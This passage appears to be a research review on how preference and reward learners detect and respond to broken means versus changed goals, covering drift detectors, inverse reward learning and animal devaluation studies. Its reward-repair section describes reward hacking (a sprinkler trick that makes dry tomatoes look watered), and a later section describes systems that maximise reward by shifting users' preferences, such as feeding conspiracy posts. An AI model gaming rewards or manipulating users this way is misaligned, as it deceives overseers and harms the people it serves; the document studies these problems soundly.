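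Some detectors can run on either inputs or outcomes, and what they can find depends on which they are given. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) applied CUSUM and ADWIN directly to input data, but had to generate substitute labels for the Drift Detection Method. In the token example, a learner that filled in missing results from its own predictions would keep recording a 95% success rate after the exchange failed.

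Collecting a few real outcomes is safer. If the learner can check only one exchange in ten, chosen at random, the expected delay grows from 3 exchanges to about 29, but the test still works. The learner can also monitor an earlier step in the chain. Records of meals would show that the exchange had failed even if nobody measured satisfaction, but not that the food had become inedible.

### A learner that stops using the means

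A learner that stops taking tokens after an alarm also stops gathering evidence about them, so if somebody later repairs the exchange, the learner may never find out. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* calls this endogenous censoring, because the model's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. A lender has the same problem, since it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

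Random audits let a learner that has been avoiding the token detect when the exchange works again. Suppose the learner takes the token once in every 20 choices, even when it expects the snack to be better. While the exchange works only 10% of the time, the person loses 2 on each audit, or an average of 0.1 per choice. Once the exchange works 95% of the time again, a test with a threshold of ln 1000 needs about 3.5 exchanges to detect the repair, which takes about 69 choices. Without audits, the person would lose 6.5 on every choice after the repair for as long as the learner kept avoiding the token.

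People who follow the noisy choice rule unintentionally carry out such audits. Someone who has adapted to the failure still takes the token 27% of the time, so a learner watching their exchanges could detect the repair after about 13 choices. A system that always picks the option with the highest estimated value produces no such evidence.

A learner can also use the Bayesian algorithm to decide when to try the exchange again. If one change is expected per 1,000 choices, the probability that the exchange has changed at least once reaches one half after 693 choices without an exchange. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies the algorithm to a learner that picks each option with the probability that it is the best. If each option can change separately, the value of an option that the learner hasn't picked for a while becomes more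 uncertain, and the learner eventually tries it again.

Most drift detection research pays little attention to repairs. Iovine and colleagues treat detection as one-sided because only a drop in performance calls for action. That makes sense for a classifier that keeps making predictions regardless, but a preference learner that has stopped using a means must also detect when that means becomes useful again.

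### Gradual and recurring changes

Links can also weaken slowly, as when more and more shops stop accepting a currency. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, show why this is hard to measure. Comparing two windows of data measures the difference between those windows, and a window that spans a gradual change mixes old conditions with new ones. Suppose the exchange's success rate falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.10 over 100 exchanges. The first half averages about 0.74 and the second about 0.31, so comparing them shows only half of the fall. Shorter windows at each end would give averages closer to the starting and final rates, but each average would be based on fewer exchanges.

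When the change is gradual, CUSUM's response depends on the size of the fall the learner tunes it for. If the learner tunes it for a fall to 0.10, the total tends to rise only once the success rate drops below 0.56, compared with 0.89 for a fall to 0.80. The best setting depends on the success rate at which the person would want to switch. In the token example that rate is 0.30, so a learner could reasonably ignore the early part of the decline.

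Recurring changes need a different response. If the exchange closes every weekend, a learner that discards its records at every alarm will relearn the same two success rates each week, and will be wrong for the first few exchanges after each change. It would do better to keep both sets of records or to include the day of the week in its inputs. With the day included, the relation no longer changes, and an alarm on a Tuesday means something new has happened.

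### How well detectors perform in practice

Detectors do much worse in recent benchmarks than the token example suggests. Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors, with 50 trials for each dataset and type of change, and tuned each detector on the datasets they weren't using to test it. The table gives average results for label swaps, the changes most like a broken link. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is based on the share of changes the detector found in time.

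| Detector | What it monitors | F1, abrupt | Recall, abrupt | Precision, gradual | Recall, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| STEPD | Errors | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| CUSUM | Errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Drift Detection Method | Errors | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| STUDD | Errors in imitating the model | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
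| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even SEED, the best detector for label swaps, missed many changes and raised many false alarms. STUDD's recall of 0.41 overstates how well it detects changes, because a detector that raises enough alarms will sometimes raise one at the right time by chance. Another detector, GMA, found every label swap, but at most about 8% of its alarms were correct.

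The task was harder than monitoring one exchange because each detector received a single stream of errors from a classifier with two to ten classes, and the swap affected only one class. The classifier also kept learning, so its error rate could fall again before the detector had received enough errors to detect the swap. The low scores therefore don't contradict the delay formula, but they are a reason to monitor individual links where possible.

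The results also depend heavily on the model whose errors the detector monitors. For label swaps in data from an electricity market, ADWIN scored 0.19 with one type of classifier and 0.68 with another. Iovine and colleagues found a similar effect on an artificial stream with gradual changes. When the Drift Detection Method monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, it went about 238,000 observations between false alarms, but only about 1,400 with a decision tree. With the probabilistic classifier, it missed 70% of the changes and took about 2,700 observations to detect the rest. ADWIN missed 40% and took about 520 observations to detect the rest, with a false alarm roughly every 9,700 observations.

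Their main benchmark covered 10 detectors, 16 data streams and nine settings of the model that supplied the errors. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but it was also among the most prone to false alarms. The Drift Detection Method raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. No detector was best on every measure. All ran with default settings, which probably put some at a disadvantage.

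Gower-Winter and colleagues question whether detectors are worth using. In 11 real or partly real data streams, they compared models that reset after an alarm with models that reset or retrained on a fixed schedule. On the electricity data, a simple classifier was right 86.3% of the time when it restarted every 60 examples, compared with 82.4% when it used the Drift Detection Method. On insect data with abrupt changes, however, scheduled resets scored 54.2% and the ADWIN detector scored 63.2%. The type of model often mattered more than either strategy. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, ranked near the top overall when it retrained at regular intervals on all the data so far.

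Better predictions after an alarm don't prove that the alarm was correct, because retraining on recent data often improves predictions even when the alarm was false. In most real data streams, nobody knows when changes occurred, so nobody can check whether an alarm was correct.

Regular retraining needs outcomes, just as a detector does. A preference learner that retrains only on the choices of someone with an outdated belief will learn the same preference again, even if it gives old data less weight. A learner that monitors a named link can also check its alarms by trying the exchange a few more times, which the benchmarks' detectors cannot do.

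## Experiments with reward learners after a change

Detecting a change helps only if the learner can respond to it, and the response depends on what the learner has stored. Researchers study this by training a system, changing something and measuring how well the system then performs. In some experiments, the world changes but the goal stays the same, such as when a link breaks. In others, the goal changes. Good results in one kind of experiment imply little about the other, because a system that can find its way through a rearranged maze may still fail when the person it serves wants to go somewhere else.

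### A reward that outlasts the dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what form a learned reward must take to stay correct when the dynamics change and the goal does not. The difficulty comes from reward shaping. Let Φ give each state any number. Then the shaped reward

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same best policy as the true reward r, because an agent that collects Φ on entering a state gives it back on leaving. This is the ambiguity, described earlier, that demonstrations from one environment cannot resolve.

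If the learner stores r̂ as one number for each state and action, that number goes out of date when the action starts leading to a different state, because it includes the Φ of the old one. A learner that assigns a reward of 9.5 to taking a token has made this error, a form of conflation.

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in a chosen range. They prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward can be disentangled from all dynamics only if it also depends only on the state. A reward that depends on the action can encode where the action usually leads, and restricting the reward to states prevents this.

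Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two models against each other. A discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from an agent's, while the agent learns to behave so that the discriminator cannot. The discriminator bases its judgement of each step on a score:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g serves as the reward, and h captures any shaping. If each action has only one possible outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. The learner in the token example needs a record of these same two numbers. After a change, developers can discard h and train a new agent on g.

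In a small test with 16 states, the state-only version of the reward learner recovered the true reward, and agents trained on that reward were still optimal under newly sampled dynamics. A version that also used actions recovered something like an advantage function, and agents trained on it did only slightly better than random under the new dynamics.

The next test was a maze in which the expert had to pass a wall on its left side to reach a goal. The researchers then moved the wall so that the only way through was on the right. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently led new agents to the goal. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged agents to take the old route, which the wall now blocked.

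In a third test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. The researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. An agent trained on the learned state-only reward turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy copied from the original ant did not move forward and scored −58.8. The learned reward therefore worked far better than copying, but its agent scored less than half of the 315.5 achieved by an agent trained on the true reward.

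The restriction to states lowers performance when nothing changes. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840, slightly above the expert's 1,811.

The maze experiment is close to a case of a broken link, because going left was a means of reaching the goal until the wall blocked it, and the goal stayed where it was. But the researchers supplied the new maze and trained new agents in it, so AIRL did not have to detect the change. AIRL also could not have distinguished a broken link from a changed end. If the expert had started to want a different corner of the maze, g would still have rewarded agents for reaching the old one.

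### State-only rewards can still hide a means

Fu and colleagues' guarantee requires chains of connections to join all the states in the environment. Two states are connected if some state can lead to either in a single step. The token example doesn't meet this requirement. The counter leads to holding a token or eating a snack, and holding a token leads to a meal or to nothing, but no chain joins the first pair of states to the second.

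As a result, a reward of 9.5 for holding a token and 0 for eating a meal fits the person's choices just as well as a reward of 0 for the token and 10 for the meal. Both rewards depend only on the state, but only the second leads to good advice once the exchange fails.

The person's choices would settle the question if they could also wait in every state. Someone who enjoyed holding a token would often keep it for a while, and someone who wanted the meal would usually hand it over. Fu and colleagues mention staying put as one way to meet their requirement.

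After other researchers found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly in some settings, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) proposed a different condition in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving between n states under the best policy, and I the identity matrix. They state that the learned reward is correct up to a constant if and only if P − I has rank n − 1. They also consider the case where P is unknown. For large random matrices, one singular value is 0 and all the others are close to 1, so the condition almost always holds.

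The token example shows that this condition is not sufficient. Its matrix has the required rank of 4, since the person can eventually reach the counter from any state. Yet the two rewards above fit the same behaviour and imply different actions when the exchange fails. The condition uses only the average movement under the policy, whereas the ambiguity depends on which choices the person has in each state. Randomly drawn matrices are also a poor model of an exchange counter, because in them every state can lead to every other.

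Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor transfer comes mainly from the training algorithm. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, and training the new agent with one that reuses old data. Better training may well help in the maze, but it cannot supply information that the demonstrations lack.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

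Designers often write a reward themselves, with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a system should treat such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to pick rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true worth of the behaviour it produces in training)

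Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible true reward. If two possible true rewards would rate all behaviour in the training environment equally, the written reward gives no reason to prefer either.

The exact calculation takes a lot of compute because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. One shortcut is to work out how an agent would behave in training under the written reward, treat that behaviour as if it were β expert demonstrations, and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

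In the main test, a robot had to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer's map contained no lava, so the written reward did not penalise it. On a new map with lava, a robot that optimised the reward as written drove straight through it. The other robot accounted for the possibility that a designer who wanted it to avoid lava could have written the same reward, so it went round.

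Another test is closer to a broken link. Two sensors always matched on the training map's terrain, but on the new map some squares registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot headed for these squares because its reward relied on a single sensor. The cautious robot went to a target that registered on both.

The same reasoning applies to a designer who writes a reward of 9.5 for each token when the exchange succeeds 95% of the time. Suppose the learner initially considers two explanations equally likely. In the first, the designer values tokens at 9.5 and meals at 0. In the second, the designer values tokens at 0 and meals at 10. A token is worth 9.5 under both, so the written reward doesn't favour either. When the success rate falls to 10%, a token is still worth 9.5 under the first explanation but only 1 under the second.

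The learner's next choice depends on how it handles uncertainty. The token's two possible values average 5.25, so a learner that maximises the average still prefers the token to a snack worth 3. A learner that maximises the worst case takes the snack, because the token might be worth only 1.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that a planner can apply the worst case to each state separately or to a whole course of action. If it is applied to each state, the worst reward is 0 for both holding a token and a meal, so the learner would refuse tokens even while the exchange worked. Applied to the whole plan, the worst case is 9.5 before the failure and 1 after it, which gives the right choice both times.

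Inverse reward design therefore leaves open whether the token is a means, and it detects when the answer starts to matter. It does not detect that the exchange has failed. If the learner's model still showed the exchange working, the two explanations would agree and the learner would carry on as before. The method also assumes that the true reward is the same in the new environment as in training. If the designer stopped wanting meals, nothing in the method would make the learner less certain.

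### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A cautious learner avoids the token but doesn't find out what the designer meant. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask people instead. Their method starts with a written reward and repeats three steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Ask a judge to compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which need not be good.
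3. Fit a correction to the judge's answers and add it to the written reward.

The fitting step favours small corrections. If the written reward already ranked a pair of behaviours correctly, the method pushes the correction for that pair towards zero. If it ranked the pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raise the reward of the better one. The researchers chose this rule because most known exploits involve a reward that is too high somewhere, and they relax it over time in case it is wrong.

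One test uses a small garden where an agent should water all the tomatoes. The written reward counts tomatoes that look watered. This count is normally a good guide, but dry tomatoes also look watered when the agent steps on a sprinkler square. An agent trained on this reward never waters all the tomatoes. The reference policy waters only some of them, but comparing the agent with this policy was enough to find and correct the fault.

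The other tests involved controlling traffic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. The method's agents outperformed the reference policy in all four settings. They also matched or beat the agents from every competing method, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. The advantage was smallest in the traffic task. In the insulin task, very long training on the repaired reward made performance worse.

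Suppose the written reward gives 9.5 for a token and 3 for a snack, and the exchange then starts failing most of the time. Judges who compare whole episodes will prefer a snack to a failed exchange and a meal to a snack. The written reward gets only the first comparison wrong, so the method will tend to leave successful exchanges alone and subtract about 9.5 from failed ones. If the exchange works 10% of the time, a token is worth 0.95 on average under the corrected reward, close to its true value of 1.

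If the person had stopped wanting meals instead, judges would also prefer a snack to a successful exchange, and the correction would lower the reward for both outcomes. A developer could therefore tell a broken link from a changed end by checking which rewards the correction lowers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this. In their experiments, the reward was wrong from the start rather than becoming wrong during use.

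The judge in these experiments was a program with access to the true reward. A person who saw only how the tomatoes looked would approve of the sprinkler trick.

### Recognising the goal in unfamiliar objects

In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) tested rewards in settings with new objects. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. A reward learned from this demonstration might favour only paintbrushes, which would not help when the next class needs modelling clay. A system that looks for similar objects might pack a dish scrubber, which resembles a paintbrush, or a toothbrush, which has a similar name.

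GIFT prompts a language model with the person's demonstrations and examples of behaviour the person doesn't prefer, and the model infers an intention that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot encounters a new object, the language model checks whether the object serves that intention. If it does, the robot treats it as the familiar object that played the same role and applies the old reward without retraining.

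The tests used four tabletop tasks and more than 50 objects. The main measure was how often the reward correctly predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next best method by 7% in the two simpler tasks and by 20% in the two harder ones. It also chose suitable objects when tested on a physical robot arm.

Inferring the intention brings the learner closer to the person's end, since a person packs a paintbrush to make art. This inference would help a learner find a substitute for a token, such as a voucher that the canteen accepts. But GIFT judges objects from descriptions, and a useless token has the same description as a working one. Unless someone adds to the description that the exchange has failed, the system will match the token to itself and give it the old reward. It also wouldn't detect that the person no longer wanted to make art. Amin and colleagues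 acknowledge that GIFT doesn't yet measure its confidence or abstain when confidence is low.

### Giving old preferences less weight

In all these tests the person's goal stayed the same. But when developers collect comparisons for a chat assistant over a long period, people's preferences can shift. A standard learner then treats the old and new comparisons as one noisy set and learns whichever preference is more common.

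*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The adapted version multiplies a comparison's weight by a discount factor, usually 0.95, once for each time step since someone made the comparison.

The experiments used existing datasets, modified so that preferences changed over 100 time steps. In one dataset, answers to questions about world affairs moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. In another, the labels came from one reward model until step 51, 66 or 81, and from a different one afterwards. In a third, the labels first favoured helpful replies and later favoured safe ones.

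On the world affairs questions, the new method predicted current preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard methods. The gap reached about 20 percentage points when a sudden change was recent and affected most of the labels. When preferences did not change, the new method did as well as the standard one. Adding the date to each prompt to help the model infer the trend made little difference.

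The advantage of discounting grows when the change is recent because more of the data are out of date. If preferences change at step 51, half the data are out of date, but after discounting they carry only 7% of the weight. If preferences change at step 81, 80% of the data are out of date, and they carry 35% of the weight. In the second case, a standard method would learn the old preference, but the discounted method would still favour the new one.

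The method discounts old data whether or not a change has occurred, so it doesn't detect changes. The experiment on the helpfulness and safety dataset also used the known date of the change to set the discount factor, but a deployed system would not have that date.

Discounting is also slow. In the token example, once the person has adapted to the failed exchange, a learner with a discount factor of 0.95 per choice needs about 22 new choices before it favours the snack, compared with about 4 for a well-tuned alarm on the same choices.

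Son and colleagues include environmental changes and new information among the causes of shifting preferences. Their method responds to every cause the same way, so after a link breaks it would also forget the old choices between meals, which are still good evidence.

### Tracking several objectives at once

A learner can avoid some of this waste by scoring each objective separately. Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, study agents that must balance several objectives whose weights change with circumstances, without being told the current weights. In their method, Dynamic Preference Inference, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, updates it from recent experience, and chooses actions that suit the likely weights.

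The researchers tested the method on managing queues, navigating mazes and controlling simulated machines, where events changed the objectives partway through. After these changes, it performed better than both agents with fixed weights and a rule-based way of adjusting the weights.

A different study with the same main title, *Learning What Matters Now* (2025), found a similar pattern in agents that gather information under changing priorities. When priorities stayed the same, three learning methods ended up performing about equally well. After priorities changed once, all three performed worse. The method designed for such changes returned to near its best level, while the other two stayed below their earlier performance. The specialized method also recovered after repeated changes.

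Separate scores could help distinguish a broken link from a changed end. In the token example, a learner could record both how many meals the person gets and how much the person cares about meals. A failed exchange would lower only the first score, while a change in taste would affect only the second. But someone has to decide in advance that meals are an objective and tokens are not. The reported tests of Dynamic Preference Inference also changed the objectives, so they don't show whether the method would wrongly revise its weights if only the dynamics changed.

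### An alarm for every user

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, November 2026) introduces a system of the same name that reacts to signs that a preference has changed. The system chooses which of several replies to show a user, then receives the user's rating of that reply only. If it always shows the reply with the highest predicted rating, it may never detect that the user would now prefer another.

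PEARL keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. After every rating, the new average is 30% of the old one plus 70% of the latest error. When the average rises, the system becomes more likely to try replies whose ratings are uncertain.

When an error is larger than the running average for that user, and that average isn't already tiny, PEARL also raises its uncertainty, but only about the kind of reply that caused the error. A user who starts to want longer answers, for example, probably still wants accurate ones.

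The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models. After initial training, the researchers inverted some users' ratings, so that their favourite replies became their least favourite. The next table gives average ratings at the end of the test, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of users with inverted ratings | PEARL | Always shows the expected favourite, keeps learning | Stops learning after initial training | Random choice |
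|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

A system that stopped learning did worse than chance when most users had changed. Most of the improvement over that system came from continuing to learn, and PEARL added another 2 to 5 points. When half the users had changed, selective forgetting accounted for 2.5 of PEARL's 4 points. A method that discarded everything outside a recent window scored at most 0.560, barely better than chance, which supports the earlier argument for keeping records that are still good.

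Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy report a detection delay of one interaction. This follows mathematically from the running average, which after one rating is at least 70% of the size of the new error. A single unusual rating can also trigger a false alarm, and the result puts no limit on how often this happens. The selective forgetting step runs in about 40% of interactions. This is acceptable in PEARL because a false alarm only makes it try a few more alternatives, which the table shows does almost no harm when preferences are stable. A learner that abandoned a means after every alarm would need a stricter test.

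Recovery also takes much longer than detection. With half the users changed, PEARL scored 0.544 after one pass through the data, no better than the system without exploration after allowing for chance. It scored 0.574 after five passes and 0.641 after ten.

PEARL's alarm depends only on the size of the error, so it would react in almost the same way to a failing exchange and a less valuable meal. Suppose a person rates each token by what it brought them, and the learner predicts 9.5 every time. The average error is about 1 while the exchange works. It rises to 8.6 if the exchange's success rate falls to 10%, and to 8.5 if the meal's worth falls to 1.05.

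The individual ratings differ between the two events. After the exchange fails, the person rates a token 10 about one time in ten and 0 otherwise, whereas after the change in taste almost every rating is 1.05. A learner that kept the full pattern of ratings, or recorded whether each exchange succeeded, could tell the two events apart, but the running average discards that information.

### When the learner causes the change

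The researchers in these experiments decided when preferences would change, but a deployed system can also change them itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds a variable for the person's state of mind to the ordinary state. This variable determines how the person judges each event. The system's actions can alter both the ordinary state and the person's state of mind.

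In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theory posts or do nothing. Bob gives the first post a reward of −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further post a reward of 100. If the system maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at the time, over three or more steps, its best policy is always to show him the posts. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

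If the system learns Bob's reward once, before he changes, and keeps it fixed, it no longer has this incentive. If it learns the reward after he changes, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and helps to maintain his new views. The paper compares eight possible objectives for such a system. Each one either permits influence that people would probably object to or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

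A learner that had data only on Bob's reactions would correctly record that his end had changed, but it could not identify its own part in the change. A record of what the system did before each change would help. Developers could also withhold the posts from randomly chosen users and check whether their preferences change anyway.

A system's influence on a person can also hide a broken link. Suppose the system keeps offering tokens after the exchange fails, and praises the person's growing collection until they want tokens for their own sake and take them as often as before. The system's predictions are as accurate as before, so an alarm based on prediction errors doesn't go off, even though the person is getting far fewer meals.

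The framework doesn't distinguish a broken link from a changed end, because its state-of-mind variable includes both beliefs and preferences. Learning that tokens can no longer be exchanged for meals and losing the taste for meals would both count as changes in how the person judges a token. A learner would have to separate beliefs from preferences in that variable before it could use the framework to find the cause.

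### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments breaks the link between an instrumental preference and its end, keeps the end fixed, and measures whether the learner detects the break. The experiments with the moved wall and the disagreeing sensors come closest to breaking the link, but they measured what agents did in the new environment. PEARL includes an alarm, but its tests inverted people's ratings directly.

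A suitable test could use simulated people, as many of these studies did. In one version, the exchange's success rate would fall from 95% to 10%. In another, the exchange would keep working but the meal's value would fall from 10 to 1.05. The token's average value falls to about 1 in both, so a learner could not tell them apart by tracking only average satisfaction. A third version with no change would measure false alarms, and a fourth would break the exchange without the simulated person noticing. The researchers would record how many exchanges each learner needed to raise an alarm, and how often it named the right cause.

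## Experiments on how animals and people give up a means

Since about 1980, psychologists have run experiments on rats that closely resemble the missing test. In outcome devaluation, they spoil a food but leave the lever that produces it unchanged, which corresponds to a changed end. In contingency degradation, they keep the food as good as before but deliver it just as often whether or not the rat presses the lever, which is the closest match to a broken link. These experiments show how readily animals and people give up a means, and a preference learner needs this information to interpret their behaviour.

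### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then taught one group to avoid the food it had worked for, and a control group to avoid the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, the first group pressed less than the control group. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because a later check found the two groups' aversions about equally strong.

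The rats took this test in extinction, meaning that pressing the lever produced no food. If the lever had delivered the spoiled food, the rats could have learned to press less just from the unpleasant taste that followed. Without food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that the food is now bad. A learner that stores the value of a meal and the chance of getting one can do the same. Extinction also breaks the link between lever and food, but it does so for both groups, so comparing them is still fair.

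*Stimulus control of habits* (2023) shows that the choice of test can affect the conclusion. When the lever delivered no pellets, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed it as much as rats without one. Once it delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. A researcher who had run only the test with pellets might have concluded that these rats were deciding whether to press based on whether they wanted the pellets.

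### Making the lever pointless

L. J. Hammond introduced the modern form of contingency degradation in 1980. Experimenters set two chances of reward, one for each second with a press and one for each second without. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version in which rats learned two actions, one for grain pellets and one for chocolate pellets. The first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. The researchers then began delivering one kind of pellet free, with the same 1-in-20 chance in every second without a press.

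In a 20-minute session, a rat could now expect 60 pellets of that kind whether it pressed every second or never pressed. Pressing was still the only way to get the other kind. This comparison matters because free food also makes an animal less hungry. *Controlling one's world* used a similar design with primates and juice, and gave a different free juice in the control sessions for the same reason.

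Animals need some experience of the new arrangement before they respond to it. In *Updating of action–outcome associations is prevented by inactivation*, seven rats with normal brain function pressed significantly less in their third session with free food than in their first. Rats with part of the brainstem temporarily switched off showed no significant change.

The procedure also shows a gap in the monitoring scheme for tokens. A pellet follows a press 5% of the time both before and after the change, so a monitor that recorded only what happened after presses would miss the change. It would also miss the change if the canteen began to give everyone a free meal, since the exchange would still work 95% of the time. A learner therefore also needs to track how often the end arrives without the means.

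### Habits in rats

In 1982 Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed a lever less once the food it delivered had been spoiled, but extensively trained rats carried on pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that a long series of studies has replicated the result. Psychologists call the persistent behaviour a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger the action directly, without the animal predicting its outcome. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), devaluation reduced lever pressing by mice with short training but not by mice with extended training.

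The amount of training doesn't reliably show whether a behaviour has become a habit, though. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) tested groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training, and only the 8-day group adjusted to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, but as training went on, some rats became more sensitive and others less. A preference learner therefore can't tell whether taking a token is now a habit from how often someone has done it.

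### The search for habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues published an experiment with 31 participants that, for several years, was the only one to show that longer training produces habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce the effect.

Two of the attempts used threats. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and checked whether the students still pressed the pedal at its signal. The second attempt used a loud noise instead of shocks. In a third, 43 people learned which keys earned which outcomes, practising some for one day and others for three. They then had to stop responding for outcomes that had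 lost their value, and did so equally well after one day of practice and after three.

The last two attempts copied the 2009 experiment, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they wanted no more. In the test that followed, they could press for both snacks but received neither. The table shows the change in their pressing rate from training to test, in presses per second.

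| Place and length of training | Average presses in training | Change for the snack they still wanted | Change for the snack they had eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 |
| New York, 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 |
| Amsterdam, 1 day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 |
| Amsterdam, 3 days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 |

A habit should make the two changes more alike, because a habitual action doesn't depend on what the person wants. But in New York the gap between them was 0.66 after one day of training and 0.84 after three. In Amsterdam it was about 1.4 after either length of training. In both places the data were nearly four times as probable if the length of training made no difference to the gap as if it did. People who trained longer in Amsterdam did, however, agree more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to.

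These failures don't show that people have no habits. De Wit and colleagues note that participants in all five experiments kept responding to some extent for outcomes they no longer wanted. They also cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, far longer than the training in any of their experiments. Rats that can choose between actions during training stay sensitive to devaluation even when the training is long. Preference learners mostly learn from choices between options, so habits may distort their data less than the early single-lever experiments suggest.

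Later results are mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the task to a game on people's phones. Longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged players tended to keep adjusting to devaluation despite more practice and more rewards. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a form of the degraded contingency test in which responding prevents the reward, and it did not reveal habits.

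A person who clearly fails to adjust may have a strong habit, or may be poor at using what they know about outcomes. De Wit and colleagues favour the second explanation for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who adjust less than others in such tests. In this group, failures to adjust went along with weaker knowledge of which response led to which outcome, and brain scans showed no difference in the regions associated with habits.

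### Having to taste the change

An animal can also persist because it hasn't yet found out that it no longer likes the outcome. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) recounts experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session, and an injection then made them ill. Only rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed less. The animal learns the outcome's new value by consuming it, which psychologists call incentive learning.

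Changes in appetite work similarly. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

In the 1990s, Robert Rescorla challenged the idea that rats must taste a food again after an illness before they will work less for it. His rats worked less after one bout of illness, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues proposed that whether rats need another taste depends on how far an action is from the outcome. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half the rats received an injection that caused illness straight after the session. The other half received it six hours later, too late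 to associate the illness with the sugar. In an extinction test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less than the others did, but the initial action just as much.

In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after training, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Those rats performed the initial action less, but tasting the sugar had no further effect on the final action. The researchers suggest that signs of food directly influence the action an animal performs just before eating, whereas earlier steps depend on its stored estimate of the food's value.

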